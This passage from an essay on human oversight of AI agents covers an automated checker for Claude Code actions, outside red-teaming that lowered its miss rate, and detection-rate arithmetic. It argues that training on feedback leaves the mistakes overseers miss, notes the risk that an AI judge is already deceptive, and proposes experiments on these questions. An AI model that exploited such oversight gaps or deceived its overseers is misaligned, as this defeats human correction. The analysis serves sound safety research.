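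Somebody also has to supervise the checker. If it blocked 89 per cent of the better agent's two failures a week, one would get past it and reach a person about every four and a half weeks. Anthropic has outside specialists attack its checker, which finds weaknesses faster than waiting for them to appear. In one exercise, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, supplied artificial attacks, and the checker's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. Claude Code returns to manual approval if the checker blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. People therefore take over in unusual or dangerous situations after a long period with little to approve, a problem Bainbridge described in 1983.

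AI's uneven reliability could help overseers or mislead them. Rabanser and colleagues found moderate gains in reliability on customer service tasks and hardly any on general assistant tasks. Someone who uses one agent for both will keep seeing failures and may stay watchful, like the volunteers in the 1993 flight simulation whose automation varied in reliability. But the same person might trust the agent with a difficult task because it had done well on easy ones. Because agents are inconsistent, even success on a task is weak evidence that the agent will succeed at it again.

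### Reasons to expect worse oversight of AI

Unlike a faulty gauge, a language model can produce a fluent explanation of a wrong answer. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took a fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy. In other work they cite, experienced programmers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said, and that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. People keep using these shortcuts because they save time and are usually right.

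Some work is also beyond the overseer's competence. The detection rate is really a product:

detection rate = share of failures examined × share recognised when examined.

If an overseer can recognise only 10 per cent of the mistakes in a legal argument or in an unfamiliar programming language, they will miss the other 90 per cent even if they examine every line. Accountability, rest and forced reviews increase only how much people examine. To recognise mistakes, people need expertise or a test that is easier than the work itself, such as running a program to see whether its output is right. Mitchell and colleagues worry that people who learn a task with AI may never acquire the expertise. This difficulty is most extreme in Herd's proposal, because the person in charge would eventually have to judge an AI more capable than themselves. He hoped that the AI would help by answering honestly,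 but acknowledged that this would fail if it were already deceptive.

The mistakes that remain in a highly reliable AI may be the ones people overlook. Mitchell and colleagues warn that training AI on people's feedback could reinforce poor oversight. Suppose an agent makes 20 mistakes, ten conspicuous and ten subtle, and its overseer catches 90 per cent of the conspicuous ones and 10 per cent of the subtle ones, or ten in all. The developers then train the agent until it no longer makes the mistakes the overseer caught. Of the ten that remain, one is conspicuous and nine are subtle. The overseer can expect to catch 1.8 of them, so the detection rate falls from 50 per cent to 18 per cent.

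The detection rate has fallen by almost two thirds, although the overseer is as attentive as before. A company that saw only the lower rate might blame complacency and order more training, but the overseer needs better tools for finding subtle mistakes. Experiments on older machines rarely have this problem, because the experimenters choose the failures and can keep them equally easy to see.

### Automation bias in European law

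The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI it classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must enable overseers to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output, a tendency it calls automation bias. Providers must also enable them to detect anomalies, override the system and stop it.

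Awareness alone is a weak remedy, and it did not reduce omission errors among Skitka's students. The duty to help people detect anomalies is more relevant, but Article 14 sets no detection rate and does not require anyone to measure one. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. If neither person relies on the other, separate confirmation should work better than sharing one display, as Skitka's pairs did.

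These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, confirms that these dates cover the part of the Act that contains Article 14. A coding agent in an ordinary software company would usually fall outside these categories.

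### Predictions that researchers could test

The older findings and the arguments above make several predictions about AI. Each needs its own measurement.

| Prediction | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Overseers with other work catch a smaller share of mistakes at 99.9% reliability than at 99% | Assign people at random to each level, plant the same mistake for all of them and record who catches it |
| The difference is much smaller for people who only check | Repeat the experiment with and without a competing task |
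| Watchfulness depends on failures per hour more than on failures per action | Vary the failure rate and the number of actions separately |
| Overseers catch fewer mistakes partly because the remaining ones are subtler | Track planted mistakes of fixed difficulty alongside real ones that experts find in a random sample of accepted work |
| Closer checking helps little when the work exceeds the overseer's competence | Record what people examine, and compare specialists with non-specialists on the same mistakes |
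| Regular forced reviews keep detection from falling over months | Assign teams at random to forced reviews or none, and plant mistakes throughout |

The first experiment would need about 95 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 60 to 40 per cent in the share of mistakes caught, if researchers score one mistake per person. At 99.9 per cent reliability, each person has to review about 1,000 actions to see one mistake, which takes over eight hours at 30 seconds an action. The group at 99 per cent should also review 1,000 actions, so that both groups are equally tired, and will see about ten mistakes. The researchers should compare the groups only on the last mistake, which must be the same in both. The experiment would take about 1,600 hours of reviewing in total, which a company such as Anthropic could afford.

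*Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* also predicts that data about an operator's working environment can show when their reviews are getting worse. The test is whether these data predict review errors better than the AI's confidence does alone. If they add nothing, sending people more cases when conditions seem good would be no better than sending them the cases in which the AI is least confident.
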